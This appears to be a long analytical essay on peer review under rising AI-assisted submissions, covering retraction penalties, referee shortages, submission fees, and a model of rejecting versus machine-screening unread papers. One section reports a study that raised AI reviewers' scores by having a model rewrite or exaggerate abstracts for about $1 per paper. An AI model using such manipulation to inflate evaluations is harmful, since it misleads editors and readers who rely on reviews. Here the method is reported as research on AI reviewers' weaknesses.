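The 2016 study that found no effect on colleagues also found that retracted papers and their authors received fewer citations, but their universities did not. Citations do not capture the cost of an inquiry or a lost donation, so universities may still suffer in ways that nobody has measured.

Funders lose money when papers are retracted. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* estimates how much the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spent on papers later retracted for misconduct. The cost per paper was higher in journals with higher impact factors.

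These penalties are poorly matched to the opportunity to check the work. A university can demand an employee's raw data, while a referee usually sees only the manuscript, and the funder has often paid for the work years before anyone writes it up. Lind's university could compare her trial's diaries with the hospital records, but on this evidence it would lose very little by never doing so.

### Whether harsh penalties discourage honest correction

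Lu and colleagues found that authors' earlier work did not lose citations when they had reported the error themselves, as happened in 21.9% of retractions. The retracted papers lost most of their citations whether or not the authors had reported the error.

Readers may be rewarding honesty, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may also be more innocent or easier to explain. An author who confessed to inventing data might not get the same treatment.

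Their averages give a rough estimate of when an author loses fewer citations by reporting an error than by keeping quiet. An author who reports an error loses about 2.9 citations a year on the retracted paper. One who keeps quiet loses nothing unless someone else finds the error, and then loses 5.3 a year, 2.9 on that paper and 2.4 on earlier work. In citations alone, reporting is better only if the chance of exposure is above 55%. The threshold is still about 35% with the larger loss on earlier work that the researchers measured after five years.

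Actual exposure rates are far lower. At a rate of 5%, the loss on earlier work would have to be about 23 times its present average for authors to benefit from reporting an error. Authors who do report errors must mostly have other reasons, such as conscience or a colleague who has already noticed.

Harsher penalties for concealed errors would not discourage authors from reporting their own errors, as long as those who do are still treated leniently, but a harsher penalty for every retraction would. If authors lost 2.4 citations a year on earlier work even when they reported the error themselves, they would do better to keep quiet unless exposure was certain. Professors with junior co-authors have a further reason to keep quiet, because reporting an error may end a student's career.

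Career stage may also affect whether an error leads to a correction or a retraction. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* found that authors with short publication records were more likely to have a paper retracted. Highly productive authors were less likely to have one retracted and more likely to publish a correction. Productive authors may make smaller errors or deal with them sooner, or they may be better at persuading a journal that a correction is enough.

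Readers can treat honest authors more kindly only if they know who reported the error. Many retraction notices give no reason, so an author who came forward can look the same as one who was caught.

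## Referee time and the growth in submissions

Most penalties for bad papers come after publication, if at all. Stopping false claims before publication depends largely on referees, who work almost entirely for free. AI has cut the time it takes to write a manuscript, but the supply of experts' time to review them hasn't kept pace.

### Unpaid work that a few people do

Balazs Aczel, Barnabas Szaszi and Alex Holcombe estimated in 2021 that researchers had spent over 100 million hours on peer review in the previous year, and that the share done in the United States was worth more than $1.5 billion. In *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point*, Hahnel assumes there are 20 million active researchers. If they shared the work equally, each would spend about five hours a year on it, but Fourie notes that a small share of researchers do most of it. Michail Kovanis and colleagues estimated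 in 2016 that a fifth of biomedical researchers wrote between 69% and 94% of the reports in their field.

In an ordinary market, a shortage of referees would raise their pay until enough people came forward. Fourie cites a 1998 paper by Maxim Engers and Joshua Gans for the point that the price of referee time doesn't work this way. An editor who is short of referees sends out more invitations instead. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, write that willing and qualified reviewers are increasingly hard to find.

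Few journals have tried paying referees. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, searched the policies of 500 leading economics journals and found some form of referee payment at ten. In the best-known experiment, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor (2014) studied 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics. One group had six weeks to report and another had four. A third could earn $100 by meeting the four-week deadline, and the journal told a fourth that it would publish how long each referee took. The shorter deadline made reports arrive much sooner, and the money sped them up further. None of these measures had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports.

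The threat of publishing referees' turnaround times had a smaller effect overall, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. This is a rare direct test of whether concern for their own reputation changes referees' behaviour, though only their reputation for punctuality was at stake.

In a later trial at the journal Critical Care Medicine, offering $250 raised the share of invited reviewers who accepted from about 48% to 53%. Reviewers offered the payment returned their reports about a day sooner, but the reports were no better. Payment at these levels therefore seems to speed up reports more readily than it recruits extra referees. The higher acceptance rate would produce about a tenth more reports from the same number of invitations, and submissions at many journals have risen by much more than that.

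### How fast submissions are growing

arXiv doesn't referee papers, but it counts them every month. Between September 2016 and September 2024 its monthly submissions roughly doubled, from 9,869 to 20,569. They almost doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the papers of that one month generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. October brought a record 42,152, even though arXiv had begun to limit each submitter to two papers a month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

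Submissions to refereed venues have also grown quickly. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 75% more papers in 2025 than in 2023. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that submissions to Transactions on Machine Learning Research tripled in a year, and that many people submitted four to six papers within a week or two.

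Outside computing, the growth is slower but widespread. Hahnel heard at a Royal Society conference that Elsevier had received 3.5 million submissions in a year, 600,000 (about 21%) more than the year before. Elsevier published 700,000 papers, so roughly four in five submissions took up somebody's time without being published.

Small journals may be under the most pressure. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that, among journals using the popular ScholarOne submission system, submissions rose by 81% at the smallest and 20% at the largest in the first quarter of 2026. According to the article, such totals can't separate AI-written papers from legitimate growth.

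One comparison suggests that a venue's openness affects how fast it grows. In the year to June 2026, economics papers on arXiv increased by about 32%, while the working-paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which takes papers only from its affiliates, hardly grew. Fourie points out that neither series counts journal submissions, so the contrast shows only where pressure is building.

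### What changed at Organization Science

Most journals publish only submission totals, but Organization Science, a leading management journal, let four of its editors examine all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews. Gartenberg and colleagues found that submissions were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it was available for the last year of the earlier period, and the comparison may understate the growth since its release.

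The editors ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that gives a score from 0 to 1. Pangram's maker reports 99.84% accuracy on human writing. An independent 2025 evaluation found that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts. At that false alarm rate, it would flag about seven of the journal's abstracts even if people had written them all.

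The editors could also use abstracts from 2021 and most of 2022 as a control, because ChatGPT hadn't been released yet. Pangram classified nearly all of them as human-written, including those from countries where English isn't the main language. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, those with high-scoring abstracts usually had heavy AI use throughout, but the abstract's score was only a rough guide to any individual paper. The program can't detect AI used for coding or analysis, and it can miss AI prose that an author has thoroughly rewritten. The editors' own article scored 8.8% although they had used AI extensively to prepare it.

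By February 2026 most submissions showed some AI writing. The number with little or none had fallen since ChatGPT's release, so papers with more AI text account for the whole increase in submissions. That doesn't prove AI caused the increase, because some of those authors would have submitted the same paper without it. A second test strengthens the case that it did. After a 2005 ranking began counting papers in prestigious journals, some business schools stepped up publishing in them. The editors compared 48 schools that did with 48 similar schools that didn't, and submissions with AI text rose more at the schools that did.

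The manuscripts also became harder to read. On the Flesch scale, which scores text by the length of its sentences and words, the average abstract in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations worse than five years earlier. AI-heavy abstracts had more jargon and longer words, though they were also more specific and less hedged. The scale doesn't measure the quality of the research.

Editors' decisions are a better guide to that. They can reject a paper without sending it to referees (desk rejection), or send it out and then reject it or invite a revision. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

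| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last column makes heavily AI-written papers look somewhat worse than they are, because they tend to be recent and about a third of those sent to referees had been neither rejected nor invited to revise. Among refereed papers with either outcome, about 15% of those scoring over 30% were invited to revise, against 23% of the rest. Editors had therefore done most of the sorting before papers went to referees, probably without knowing that AI had written the text.

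When the editors compared papers by the same author, the link between AI text and rejection disappeared. Heavy use of AI may therefore be a sign of an author whose papers would have done poorly anyway, though the journal has the same extra work either way.

AI text also appeared in more than 30% of recent reviews. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each referee's habits, and found that the AI-written ones discussed theory more and data less. That weakens the check on invented or badly recorded data. The AI reviews had no measurable effect on decisions, probably because editors ignored them and relied on the other reports or their own reading.

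### Dividing the same hours among more papers

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers and obtains three reports on each, at five hours a report, for a total of 1,500 hours. If submissions rise to 142 and referee hours stay the same, the journal can accept an average of 2.1 reports per paper, or it can keep requiring three and leave 42 papers (30%) unreviewed. Referees could also cut their time to three and a half hours per report, which may be the most likely outcome because nobody has to announce it.

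In the earlier example, each checker independently missed 30% of bad claims. Under that assumption, cutting reports from three per paper to 2.1 raises the share of bad claims that get through from 2.7% to about 8%. If every referee would miss the same tenth of bad claims, the share rises only from 11% to 14%. So a journal loses less by dropping the third report when its referees share blind spots.

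Desk rejection keeps part of the increase from reaching referees. Organization Science sent 56% of papers with little AI text to referees, compared with 30% of those with an AI score over 70%. If submissions rose from 100 to 142 and all 42 extra papers scored that high, referees would receive about 69 papers instead of 56, an increase of 23%. Editors would still have 42% more papers to read.

Organization Science coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A prestigious journal can recruit that many people, but smaller journals, where submissions are growing fastest, draw on the same experts and have less to offer them.

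*Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, notes that small increases in volume cause large delays when a system is nearly full. In the simplest textbook queue, average delay is one divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals. If a journal can handle 100 papers a month and receives 90, the gap is ten. If it receives 95, the gap is five and the average delay doubles.

Slow or hasty refereeing can also attract more weak papers. In the model of *AI and Publication Commons*, a working paper on top journals, AI assistance increases submissions, which overload referees and make their judgements less accurate. An author with a poor manuscript benefits from inaccurate refereeing, so each increase in submissions may encourage another.

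Researchers would have enough time in total to referee ten times as many papers, though the load would be heavy. Hahnel calculates that a tenfold rise would require 200 to 300 million reviews a year, and concludes that researchers couldn't write them all even if they did nothing else. But with 20 million researchers, that is at most 15 reviews each, which at five hours a review takes about 75 hours, or two working weeks, a year. Referees run short well before that point because most researchers referee little and only a few can judge any particular paper.

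### When polish no longer shows effort

Editors and referees have long saved time by judging a manuscript partly on its prose and reference list. These were quick to assess, and they were useful evidence because clear writing and well-chosen references took work.

Writing quality helps editors screen submissions only if weak papers tend to be written worse than good ones. Suppose half of submissions are good, and 80% of the good papers and 30% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 73% chance of being good. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51%, and an editor learns almost nothing from the writing.

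In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied papers on three large preprint servers. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of later publication among papers written without AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Complex writing used to be a modest sign of merit, but a reader who still relies on it will now often be wrong.

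Survey papers, which summarise a whole field, have also lost their value as a sign that the author has read widely. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) collected 10,063 computer science surveys posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024. The number of people who posted more than three in a month, with hardly any collaborators, rose every year. In a sample of ten recent surveys of one machine-learning topic, any two shared 60 to 70% of their references on average. Competent surveys of the same topic should overlap a good deal, so that figure is only weak evidence of a common AI source.

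For now, machine prose gives editors a new clue. Organization Science's editors rejected AI-heavy papers more often even after allowing for readability, so they were responding to something else in them. Gartenberg and colleagues expect this signal to change as models write better. If editors can then learn less from the prose, they may rely more on authors' names and institutions, which already influenced scores at ICLR.

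### What the extra papers may be worth

Some of the growth comes from able researchers who used to struggle to write in English. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI lowered this barrier for non-native speakers. Across the three servers, authors who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who didn't.

Organization Science's results are less encouraging. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after adjustment for AI text and readability. AI writing didn't narrow that gap. It seemed to do these teams less harm once a paper reached referees, when AI text was associated with more rejections only for other teams. The country of an author's university is only a rough guide to their first language, and one selective journal can't show whether AI has helped non-native English speakers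 elsewhere.

More papers can also mean more good ones, even if average quality falls. At the rates in the table, 100 papers with little AI text yield about twelve invitations to revise. Adding 42 papers with AI-text scores over 70% yields about one more. If the extra papers resembled those with scores of 15 to 30%, they would yield five or six, about the same rate as the first 100. The benefit depends on how people use the tools. The journal's records end before the strongest systems of 2026 appeared.

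The economist Joshua Gans, co-author of the 1998 paper on referee pay, doubts that AI will swamp journals. He spent a year testing whether AI would let him produce papers much faster and concluded that it wouldn't. But Gans was presumably trying to write papers worth putting his name on, and people who care less about quality can finish a paper in much less time.

### Charging authors for referees' time

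An author who submits a weak paper takes up other people's time and usually pays nothing for it. Journals can correct this by charging a submission fee. Of the 500 economics journals in Fourie's census of July 2026, 113 charge one, with a median of $143. The share is 68% among the top 50 journals and 2% among the bottom 50. Of 66 journals with records from 2019, 23 have since raised their fees and one has lowered its fee.

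Other fields are also starting to charge for submissions. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 introduced a $100 fee, which it waives if none of a paper's authors appears on another submission (Zachariah 2025, *The Price of Peer Review*). California Management Review began charging in September 2026 after finding that limits on the number of submissions weren't enough.

Fees of this size probably deter few people. If publishing in a journal is worth $10,000 more to an author than publishing in the next-best one, a $143 fee is worth paying if the chance of acceptance is above about 1.4%, ignoring the delay. Authors also overestimate their chances. In a survey at a large computer science conference, cited by Lawford, the typical author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only about 25% of submissions.

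Nobody knows what fee would keep submissions in line with the time referees have. Waiting also deters authors, since a paper that spends a year in one journal's queue can't be submitted anywhere else. A slow journal can therefore be badly overloaded while charging nothing. In Fourie's model, the right fee provides whatever deterrent is still needed after the delay, and he lists the data that journals would have to release before anyone could estimate it in dollars.

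A fee at one journal may also just lead authors to submit elsewhere. If half of rejected authors try again after each rejection, and there are five levels of journal to try, an average paper generates 1.94 submissions. If they all try again, it generates five. Referees as a whole save time only when a fee leads some authors to stop submitting, or to choose journals that ask for fewer reports. Some rejected papers with a lot of AI text are later published elsewhere. This happened to 1.9% of the papers Organization Science rejected with AI-text scores over 70%, compared with 0.8% of those with little AI text, although the first figure represents only about eight papers.

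Submission fees could pay referees, but less than the size of the fee suggests. If half of submissions go out for review and each needs three reports, a journal needs 1.5 reports per submission. The median fee would then cover about $95 a report, or $19 an hour for five hours' work. To pay the $250 that Critical Care Medicine offered, the journal would have to charge $375 per submission.

*More Versus Better, Part III*, published in Organization Science by its editors, suggests that journals also consider limiting how many papers each author may submit. The Accounting Review now allows each author eight new submissions in any two years. Lawford's model compares such a quota with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. Suppose each author has ten drafts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and referees can read two per author. Under a quota of two, each author sends their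 best two drafts, whose quality averages about 0.86.

A fee does slightly better, at 0.90, if all authors mind paying equally, because someone with an unusually strong batch can send more. It does worse if half the authors mind the fee twice as much, for example because they have no grant to cover it. Keeping the total down then requires a fee so high that this half submits nothing. The others send about four drafts each, and average quality falls to 0.80.

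The quota works only if authors know which of their own papers are best. Lawford cites evidence that they do from ICML, where authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the referees' scores did. A ranking doesn't show whether the author's best paper is any good, so somebody still has to read it.

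## Papers no referee reaches: reject them or screen them by machine

Even with quotas and fees, a journal may receive more papers than its referees can read. Its editors can reject the surplus unread, or run a machine screen, usually an AI model, and publish whatever passes. Fourie modeled which policy makes acceptance by the journal worth more. In Fourie's model, rejecting papers unread sometimes makes the journal's name worth less, even though it seems the safer way to protect that name.

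### How the model values a stamp

Fourie calls a paper good if it would pass a careful expert review. A share π of submissions are good. Referees read a random share p of all submissions and judge them without error. If a machine screens the rest, it passes a good paper with probability α and a bad one with probability β. Every accepted paper gets the same stamp, so readers can't tell whether a referee or a machine approved it.

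If a paper known to be good is worth 1, readers value a paper at the probability that it is good, given whether it has the stamp. The stamp's value is the difference between that probability for stamped and unstamped papers, which is also the most an author would pay to display it. Fourie's running example uses p = 0.25, α = 0.75 and β = 0.20, which are illustrative figures rather than estimates.

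Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 200 are good, and rejects everything its referees don't read. They read 250 and stamp the 50 good ones. Of the 950 papers without a stamp, 150 (15.8%) are good papers that nobody read. The value of the stamp is the difference between the shares of stamped and unstamped papers that are good, which is 1 − 0.158 = 0.842. In general, if a fraction π of submissions are good and referees read a fraction p of submissions, then a fraction π(1 − p)/(1 − πp) of the unstamped papers are good, and the value of the stamp is (1 − π)/(1 − πp).

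With a screen, the referees still approve the same 50 good papers. On average, the screen passes 112.5 of the other 150 good papers and 120 of the 600 unread bad ones. Of the 282.5 stamped papers, 57.5% are good, compared with 5.2% of the unstamped ones, so the stamp's value is the difference, 0.523.

In general, a good paper earns the stamp with probability G = p + (1 − p)α, because either a referee reads it or no referee does and the screen passes it. A bad paper earns it with probability B = (1 − p)β. The share of all papers with a stamp is m = πG + (1 − π)B. By Bayes' rule, a stamped paper is good with probability πG/m and an unstamped one with probability π(1 − G)/(1 − m). The difference between these two probabilities is π(1 − π)(G − B)/(m(1 − m)).

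| Good papers submitted | Policy for unread papers | Stamped, per 1,000 | Good among stamped | Good among unstamped | Value of stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reject | 50 | 100% | 15.8% | 0.84 |
| 20% | Screen | 283 | 57.5% | 5.2% | 0.52 |
| 60% | Reject | 150 | 100% | 52.9% | 0.47 |
| 60% | Screen | 548 | 89.0% | 24.9% | 0.64 |

### Why a cleaner stamp can be worth less

When 60% of submissions are good, a journal that rejects unread papers turns away 450 good ones. These make up more than half of the unstamped papers, so readers still think an unstamped paper is probably good, and a stamp adds little. A machine screen accepts 60 bad papers, but it also accepts most of the good ones, so a missing stamp becomes a sign that a paper is bad.

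Fourie contrasts this with a 2013 model by Emmanuel Farhi, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in which the certifier examines every applicant, so a rejection is evidence against the work. When a journal rejects papers only because it has run out of referees, the rejections carry no information about the papers.

Rejecting the papers no referee reaches gives a more valuable stamp than screening them when fewer than 41.0% of submissions are good. Above that share, screening is better. The threshold falls if the screen passes more of the good papers and rises if it passes more of the bad ones. A screen that never passed a bad paper would be better at every share. Rejecting is better at every share if the screen barely tells good papers from bad, which in the example means it passes 20% of the bad papers and fewer than about 31% of the good ones.

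Selective journals are probably well below the crossing point. Organization Science invited revisions of roughly one in ten papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. If about a tenth of submissions were good in Fourie's sense, the stamp would be worth 0.92 if the journal rejected the papers no referee reached and 0.35 if it screened them by machine.

The value of the stamp measures what authors gain from it, not how far readers can trust it. A reader deciding whether to believe Marta Lind's vitamin trial wants to know what proportion of stamped papers are good, and rejection gives the higher proportion at every share. Fourie also doesn't assume that journals try to maximise the stamp's value.

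Journals that charge authors on acceptance have a financial reason to screen unrefereed papers by machine, even when rejecting them would make the stamp more valuable. If 20% of papers are good, a journal that charged the full value of each stamp could collect about 148 from 1,000 submissions by screening and 42 by rejecting, because it would issue more than five times as many stamps by screening. Fourie proves that screening has the higher potential revenue whatever the share of good papers. If the stamp were free, an average author would also expect to gain more from submitting to the journal that screens.

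### What an author's affiliation is worth

Readers can also see where an author works, which Fourie calls pedigree. Fourie considers two groups of authors, one more likely to produce good papers. Neither the referees nor the screen has access to an author's group, but the choice of policy still affects how much readers value the affiliation.

Suppose 20% of papers from lesser-known universities and 30% of papers from famous ones are good. If the journal rejects the papers its referees don't read, 15.8% of unstamped papers from lesser-known universities are good, compared with 24.3% from famous ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. If it screens those papers by machine instead, the shares are 5.2% and 8.6%, and the gap shrinks to 3.4 points. This is because a missing stamp is stronger evidence against a paper when a machine has examined every paper the referees didn't, which pushes both shares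 toward zero.

The result reverses when both groups are strong. If 80% of one group's papers and 90% of the other's are good, the gap among unstamped papers is 12.1 points with rejection and 19.6 with screening. In the running example, the reversal occurs when the midpoint between the groups on a log-odds scale is above 0.711. Rejection always produces the wider gap when the two groups' shares of good papers add up to less than 100%. A journal that rejects unread papers to stay selective can therefore make a famous affiliation more valuable to the authors it turns away.

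Rejecting the papers no referee reaches removes the quality gap between universities among stamped papers, because every stamped paper is then good. With machine screening, 57.5% of stamped papers from the lesser-known universities are good, compared with 69.9% from the famous ones, so readers would still have reason to consider where a paper came from.

### When authors can run the screen themselves

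In August 2026 Refine, an AI referee that economists built to run technical checks, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. Authors can buy such tools too, and the economist Luis Garicano predicted that they would run their papers through the tool before submitting, so that "the AI referee will find nothing new".

Fourie adds this to the model by letting any author whose paper would fail the screen pay a cost, k, to fix the flaws it checks for. Fixing them lets the paper pass but doesn't make a bad paper good. It helps only if the paper goes to the screen, which happens with probability 1 − p. If displaying the stamp is free, fixing the flaws is worthwhile when (1 − p) times the stamp's value exceeds k.

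Every author with a failing paper would fix it if the stamp were worth more than k/(1 − p), and none would if it were worth less. When only some do, the stamp must be worth exactly k/(1 − p), plus any fee for displaying it. With 20% good papers and a cost of 0.3, for example, it is worth 0.40 instead of 0.52. The screen's accuracy no longer appears in the formula.

If fixing is cheap enough, every author does it and the screen passes every unread paper. Out of 1,000 papers, 800 then get the stamp and 600 of these are bad, so the stamp's value falls to 0.25. When 20% of papers are good, this is the only possible outcome once fixing costs less than about 0.04, or $400 if a paper known to be good is worth $10,000 to its author. A journal that rejects unread papers is unaffected, because its referees judge what the fixes don't change.

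When 60% of papers are good, gaming slightly raises the value of the stamp, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the screen had been rejecting many good papers. Fourie also accepts that fixing flaws can improve a manuscript. But readers learn nothing from a pass that every author can get. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, similarly argues that checks that become part of reviewing "stop being neutral diagnostics and become policy levers".

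### A dollar and five minutes

It can be very cheap to get a paper past an AI reviewer without fixing anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 80 rejected conference submissions, half of them AI-generated, and used a language model to rewrite only the abstracts, which make up about 3.5% of a paper's text. In each of five rounds, their program usually produced four versions, had an AI reviewer score each one six times, and kept the best. A ten-page paper took about five minutes and cost about $1.

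The researchers tried rewording the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the claims. When they used the best of the three for each paper, the average score rose for more than 60% of papers, and the rise was statistically significant for about 38%. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 from one AI reviewer, Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.88 from another, GPT 5.4 Mini.

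Luck may explain some of these successes, since three attempts at a 5% significance threshold could produce a success by chance up to 15% of the time. Both reviewers were also small, fast models. But rewritten abstracts could also raise scores from other models and under other instructions, so authors don't need to know exactly which model or instructions a journal uses.

A higher score doesn't always get a paper accepted. But if rewriting got 38% of failing papers, good and bad alike, past Fourie's screen, the stamp's value when 20% of papers are good would drop from 0.52 to 0.32, and the crossing point would rise from 0.41 to 0.52.

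Fabricated references may be disappearing too. Retraction Watch headed its weekly round-up on 28 November 2026 with the suggestion that they "may be a thing of the past". Studies of slightly older papers found that they were increasing. The librarian Aaron Tay describes an audit of 111 million references in papers on four servers, which estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number at one computing education conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. Papers in the 2026 proceedings were probably finished in 2025, so these figures would not show a later fall.

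A fall is plausible because newer AI systems can look references up. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors on research questions from 38.6% to 7%. Authors can also check their own references with CiteAudit, a web tool that verifies up to 500 citations a day for free, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

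Checking whether cited works support a paper's claims is harder than checking whether they exist. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an error rate of 29.5% on the content of its sources, and GPT-5.2 Thinking had one of 51.6%. If invented references disappear, editors will lose an easy sign that nobody read the manuscript closely. Many papers may still misreport their sources, and a program that only checks whether references exist would not catch them.

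### How AI reviews compare with expert ones

To apply the model, a journal would need to know how often its screen passes good papers and how often it passes bad ones. Most trials of AI reviewers have measured the quality of their comments instead.

The most careful of these trials, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. They rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported by evidence, compared with 48% for the best human referee on each paper and 36% for the worst. The AI's criticisms were less often correct than the best referee's (86% against 92%), but more often important.

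One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human referee had made, and a second human referee raised 26% of them. So the AI matched an expert about as well as experts match each other, which isn't very well. The raters also noted that AI reviewers tended to misjudge what was normal in a subfield, lose track of material in long papers and exaggerate minor problems.

The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have helped the AI, because human referees averaged almost nine and often included small points. More importantly for screening, journals had eventually published all 82 papers, so the trial couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would have stopped a bad one.

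In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test whether AI systems would catch them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. AI reviewers may therefore have particular trouble noticing what an author leaves out. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to nearly everything could have scored well, even though using it as a screen would reject most of the good papers too.

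The AI conference AAAI tried out AI reviews on all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, so its 5,834 responses may overrepresent enthusiasts.

Yamada and colleagues' AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers a conference had rejected, which may be the best available estimate of how often a machine passes bad papers. That rate is far above Fourie's illustrative 20%, although some of the rejected papers were probably good, and newer models may do better.

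AI reviewers can also be swayed by an author's name, as the earlier test on ICLR papers suggested. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) describes an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers, and Fourie cites it as evidence that AI evaluations respond to an author's affiliation, prominence and gender. Journals can hide names from an AI screener, though a model with web access might find a preprint that names the author.

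### Referees who read the same AI report

A journal can also use AI to help its referees instead of replacing them. But Gans (2026) shows in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that giving every referee the same AI report can leave the editor knowing less, even if it makes each referee more accurate. Referees who start from the same report may look into the same questions and repeat the same mistakes.

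In the earlier example, 9% of bad claims got past two independent checkers who each missed 30%. Suppose an AI report cuts each referee's misses to 20% but leads both to overlook the same tenth of bad claims. About 11% of bad claims then get past both. If only one referee gets the report, the two referees' errors can stay independent, in which case 6% get through. Gans finds that giving the report to one referee can work better than giving it to both.

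Kim and colleagues' data suggest that AI referees' criticisms do overlap. When two different AI models reviewed the same paper, 21% of the pairs of criticisms made the same point, compared with 3% for two human referees. Replacing one human on a panel of three with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms, but replacing all three would lose about half of the points that human referees raise.

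Many referees already consult AI privately, often using similar models. Gans argues that an official AI report can help in that case if it leads them to rely less on those tools. In an earlier post, *What to do about AI referee reports*, Gans proposed that editors generate the AI report themselves, because they need referees for judgement that a machine can't supply. In the paper, Gans warns that referees who know beforehand what the AI report will check may leave those issues to the machine, even if the report arrives after they have finished.

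Journals could test these policies without knowing which papers are really good. Gans suggests randomizing who receives the AI report, then comparing how much referees disagree.

### How much depends on perfect referees

Fourie's assumption that referees make no mistakes favours rejection. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) argues that few referees in economic theory read the proofs. It describes a correct paper that the American Economic Review rejected after three independent referees wrote reports that gave no sign that they had read its proofs. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports hallucinated references that referees missed in papers from leading conferences.

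The crossing point moves a long way when the referees or the screen are less accurate. The table uses Yamada and colleagues' error rates, 17% for human referees and 52% for the AI reviewer. All other numbers are Fourie's.

| Bad papers that referees pass | Bad papers that the screen passes | Screening gives the more valuable stamp above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 41% good papers |
| 0% | 52% | 63% |
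| 17% | 20% | 15% |
| 17% | 52% | 52% |

If referees are fallible and the screen is nearly as good as they are, screening makes sense even for a fairly selective journal. If the screen is as lenient as Yamada and colleagues' AI reviewer, rejecting the unrefereed papers is better unless most submissions are good. Fourie shows in an appendix that two imperfect checks can also produce two crossing points, so the simple rule may fail.

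The model also assumes that a rejected paper never gets a stamp elsewhere. In practice, many good papers that one journal rejects unread will appear in another. Those papers no longer improve the unstamped pool, which weakens the main argument for screening. If submitting takes money or time, weak authors are also less likely than strong ones to try a journal that rejects most papers unread, so the submissions it receives are better on average.

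Readers in the model also know how accurate the journal's checks are and how many submissions are good. Real readers know neither, and because few bad papers are ever exposed, a journal's stamp could keep its old value for years after the journal started relying on a weak screen. Fourie proposes running the same manuscripts through a machine screen and an independent expert review, which would at least measure the screen's error rates.

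### The case for screening, and for saying so

The strongest reason to screen unread papers is that rejecting them wastes good work. In the 20% example, 150 of the 200 good papers go unread, and the screen recovers about 112 of them. AI reviewers can also do checks that referees usually skip for lack of time, such as reading the code. In Kim and colleagues' trial, authors had submitted code with 74% of the papers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends using a language model as a structured, trained frontline reviewer, and says its evaluations must be transparent.

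The journal could remove much of the dilemma by disclosing how it checked each paper. Fourie notes that the comparison depends on a single stamp, and that with disclosure readers would value refereed and machine-screened papers separately. At 20% good papers, a "refereed" label would be worth 0.95, more than the 0.84 that the stamp is worth when the journal rejects unread papers. A "machine-screened" label would be worth 0.43. If every author gamed the screen, the screened label would fall to 0.20, and the refereed label would rise to 1 because the only papers without a label would be the bad ones that referees had caught.

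Journals may still prefer to give refereed and machine-screened papers the same label. Screened papers benefit from the association, and their authors would pay less for a label showing that no expert had read the work.

Screening doesn't remove the case for submission fees and quotas. In *Peer Review 2027*, Munger encourages journals to use language models for concrete tasks, such as checking that a paper's calculations can be reproduced, but expects growing output to remain a problem. Munger also suggests adding obstacles that shift some of the work of evaluation onto authors.

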